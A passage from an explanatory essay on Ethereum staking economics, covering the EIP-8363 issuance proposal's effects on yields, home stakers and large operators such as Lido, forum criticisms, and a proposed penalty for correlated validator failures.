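Rewards would begin at twice their permanent level and fall to it over 18 months. *What Is EIP-8363, and Why Does It Matter for Ethereum Staking?* (Keville, 2026) gives a final yield of 1.2%, which matches the formula's result for the 40.2 million ETH staked in July. The cut would now be deeper because more ETH has been staked since then. Staked ETH had reached 36.32% of the supply by early November (EconoTimes, *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading*, 2026).

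The proposal's supporters expect staking to keep growing under the present rules, because the yield never falls below about 1.5% and holders who don't stake lose part of their share. Small stakers would suffer first. If 80% of all ether were staked, the yield from new coins would be 1.7% and the supply would grow by 1.35%. A home staker who pays 30% income tax on her rewards would keep 1.2%, so her share of all ether would shrink, while a fund that accumulates rewards without paying tax on them would still gain. pintail and colleagues also want owners to hold enough ether themselves that users could abandon a chain controlled by large operators. If exchanges and funds held nearly all the coins, users would struggle to organise a new branch without them.

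The rule would also change what a large operator gains by growing. At present, a 1% increase in total stake lowers the yield by about 0.5%. Under EIP-8363, with 43.8 million ETH staked, it would lower the yield by about 2.9%. For an operator with Lido's 21.2% share of the stake, each new coin would reduce the rewards on its existing coins, so it would add only about 37% of its own rewards to the operator's total, compared with 89% now. With 50 million ETH staked, a new coin would reduce the operator's total rewards. This would give a company like Bitmine, which stakes its own coins, a good reason to stop adding more. A staking service would have to turn customers away to benefit, and those customers could take their coins to a competitor.

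Lower rewards would make fixed costs more important. If the yield fell to 1.1%, including fees and MEV, the home validator in the earlier example would earn about $700 a year and spend $400 of it on running costs. Fees and MEV would also become a larger part of income, and they arrive irregularly. *Practical endgame on issuance policy* makes a similar point about cutting the yield from new coins to zero, which would leave only the irregular rewards. A small staker might then wait months for a valuable block, so pooling would be more attractive, and some home stakers would leave before the exchanges did.

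In the forum discussion of *EIP-8363*, one critic argued that a realistic attacker would steal validators' keys, compromise a custodian or act through a government, and that the proposal doesn't measure how much it would reduce those risks. Another suggested cutting rewards only when staking approaches 50% of the supply. This would prevent the outcome the proposal's supporters fear most without halving the income of people who stake today. A limit near half of the supply is easier to justify than the whole new schedule, because the schedule's lower yields would slow the growth of total stake but might leave a larger share of it with the same companies.

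### Penalising failures that happen together

In 2024, Vitalik Buterin suggested raising the penalty for a missed vote when unusually many other validators miss theirs in the same slot. About 27,500 validators now vote in each slot. Suppose 140 of them normally miss their vote. If Alice's computer breaks, the number rises to 141 and she pays the ordinary penalty. If a fault stops all the validators of an operator with 10% of the stake, the number rises to nearly 2,900, about 21 times the normal level. Buterin proposed capping the penalty at four times the ordinary one, so each of this operator's validators would pay four times what Alice pays.

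Operators could reduce the extra penalty by spreading validators over different software, data centres and countries, and customers would see the difference in their yields. The penalty would also apply when well under one third of the stake failed, a level at which the inactivity leak has no effect. A home staker who used the same software as a large operator would pay more whenever that software failed, so she would have a reason to choose less common software.

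The rule would sometimes punish people for other people's mistakes. If a proposer publishes a block late, thousands of honest validators may vote for the wrong block at once. Home stakers with slow connections would be among the most likely to do so. A penalty that counted only missing votes would avoid much of this, but it would not penalize validators whose software votes on time for the wrong chain.
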